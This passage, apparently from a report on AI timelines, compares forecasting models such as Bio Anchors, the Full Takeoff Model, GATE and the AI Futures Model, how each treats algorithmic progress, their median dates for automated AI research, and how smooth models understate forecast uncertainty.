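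Researchers could partly adapt to limited compute. An Epoch AI article points out that DeepSeek, with limited hardware, found algorithms that gave leading performance without the largest amounts of compute. Forethought concludes that scale dependence is only weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress, and that it could support either side of the argument about an intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

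### How existing forecasts treat progress

Forecasting models have moved from a fixed rate of algorithmic progress to one that depends on research. Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then assumed that algorithmic progress would reduce that amount with a slow, fixed halving time. Over five years, a halving time of 30 months, for example, gives a 4× gain, while the 8 months that Ho and colleagues later measured gives 180×.

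Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE keep a compute requirement but add the research equation. Both divide AI research into tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows, which speeds up further progress in software.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that models can complete, instead of using the comparison with the brain. It has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, which speeds up experiments until the supply of experiment compute becomes the main limit. In the second, AI learns to choose research directions as well as the best people do. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers, and progress accelerates if their research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find.

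| Model | How algorithms improve | Main source of uncertainty | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | At a fixed rate | Compute needed for human-level AI | Human-level AI in 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Research equation, with growing automation | Compute requirement and pace of automation | Human-level AI in 2040; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data |
| GATE | Much the same | Much the same | Human-level AI in 2034 |
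| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Research equation, with separate coding, taste and experiment compute | 33 parameters, many of them guesses | Fully automated coding in 2032 |

The forecast events haven't happened yet, but some of the assumptions behind the forecasts have already proved wrong. AI Futures Project reports that both compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson's model had expected. Updating only those two assumptions made the model's forecast roughly a decade earlier.

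Changing the structure of a forecasting model can shift its predictions as much as new data can. The AI Futures Project's previous model predicted fully automated coding in 2027 or 2028. The forecast moved to 2032 mostly because the new model treats automated research differently. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, added about another year and a half to the simulations' median, mainly to account for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages.

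The developers' views soon moved the other way. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal estimate of taste into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better taste alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that a trend from eight small tasks will continue and apply to frontier research.

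METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches a similar date with 8 parameters instead of 33. Its median for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, even without full automation of coding or superhuman taste. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, or about 2× to 6× a year if the gain is spread evenly over nine years.

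Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that, after full automation, more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year.

All these models treat algorithmic progress as smooth. Each simulation of the AI Futures Model, for example, draws its parameters at the start and then follows the curve they imply. The curve varies between runs, but no run includes breakthroughs that arrive at random times.

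A smooth model with uncertain parameters makes short forecasts look more certain than they are, because it leaves out the randomness in when improvements arrive. When the jump model's rate is estimated from 11 years of data, this randomness accounts for 85% of the variance that large jumps contribute to a two-year forecast.
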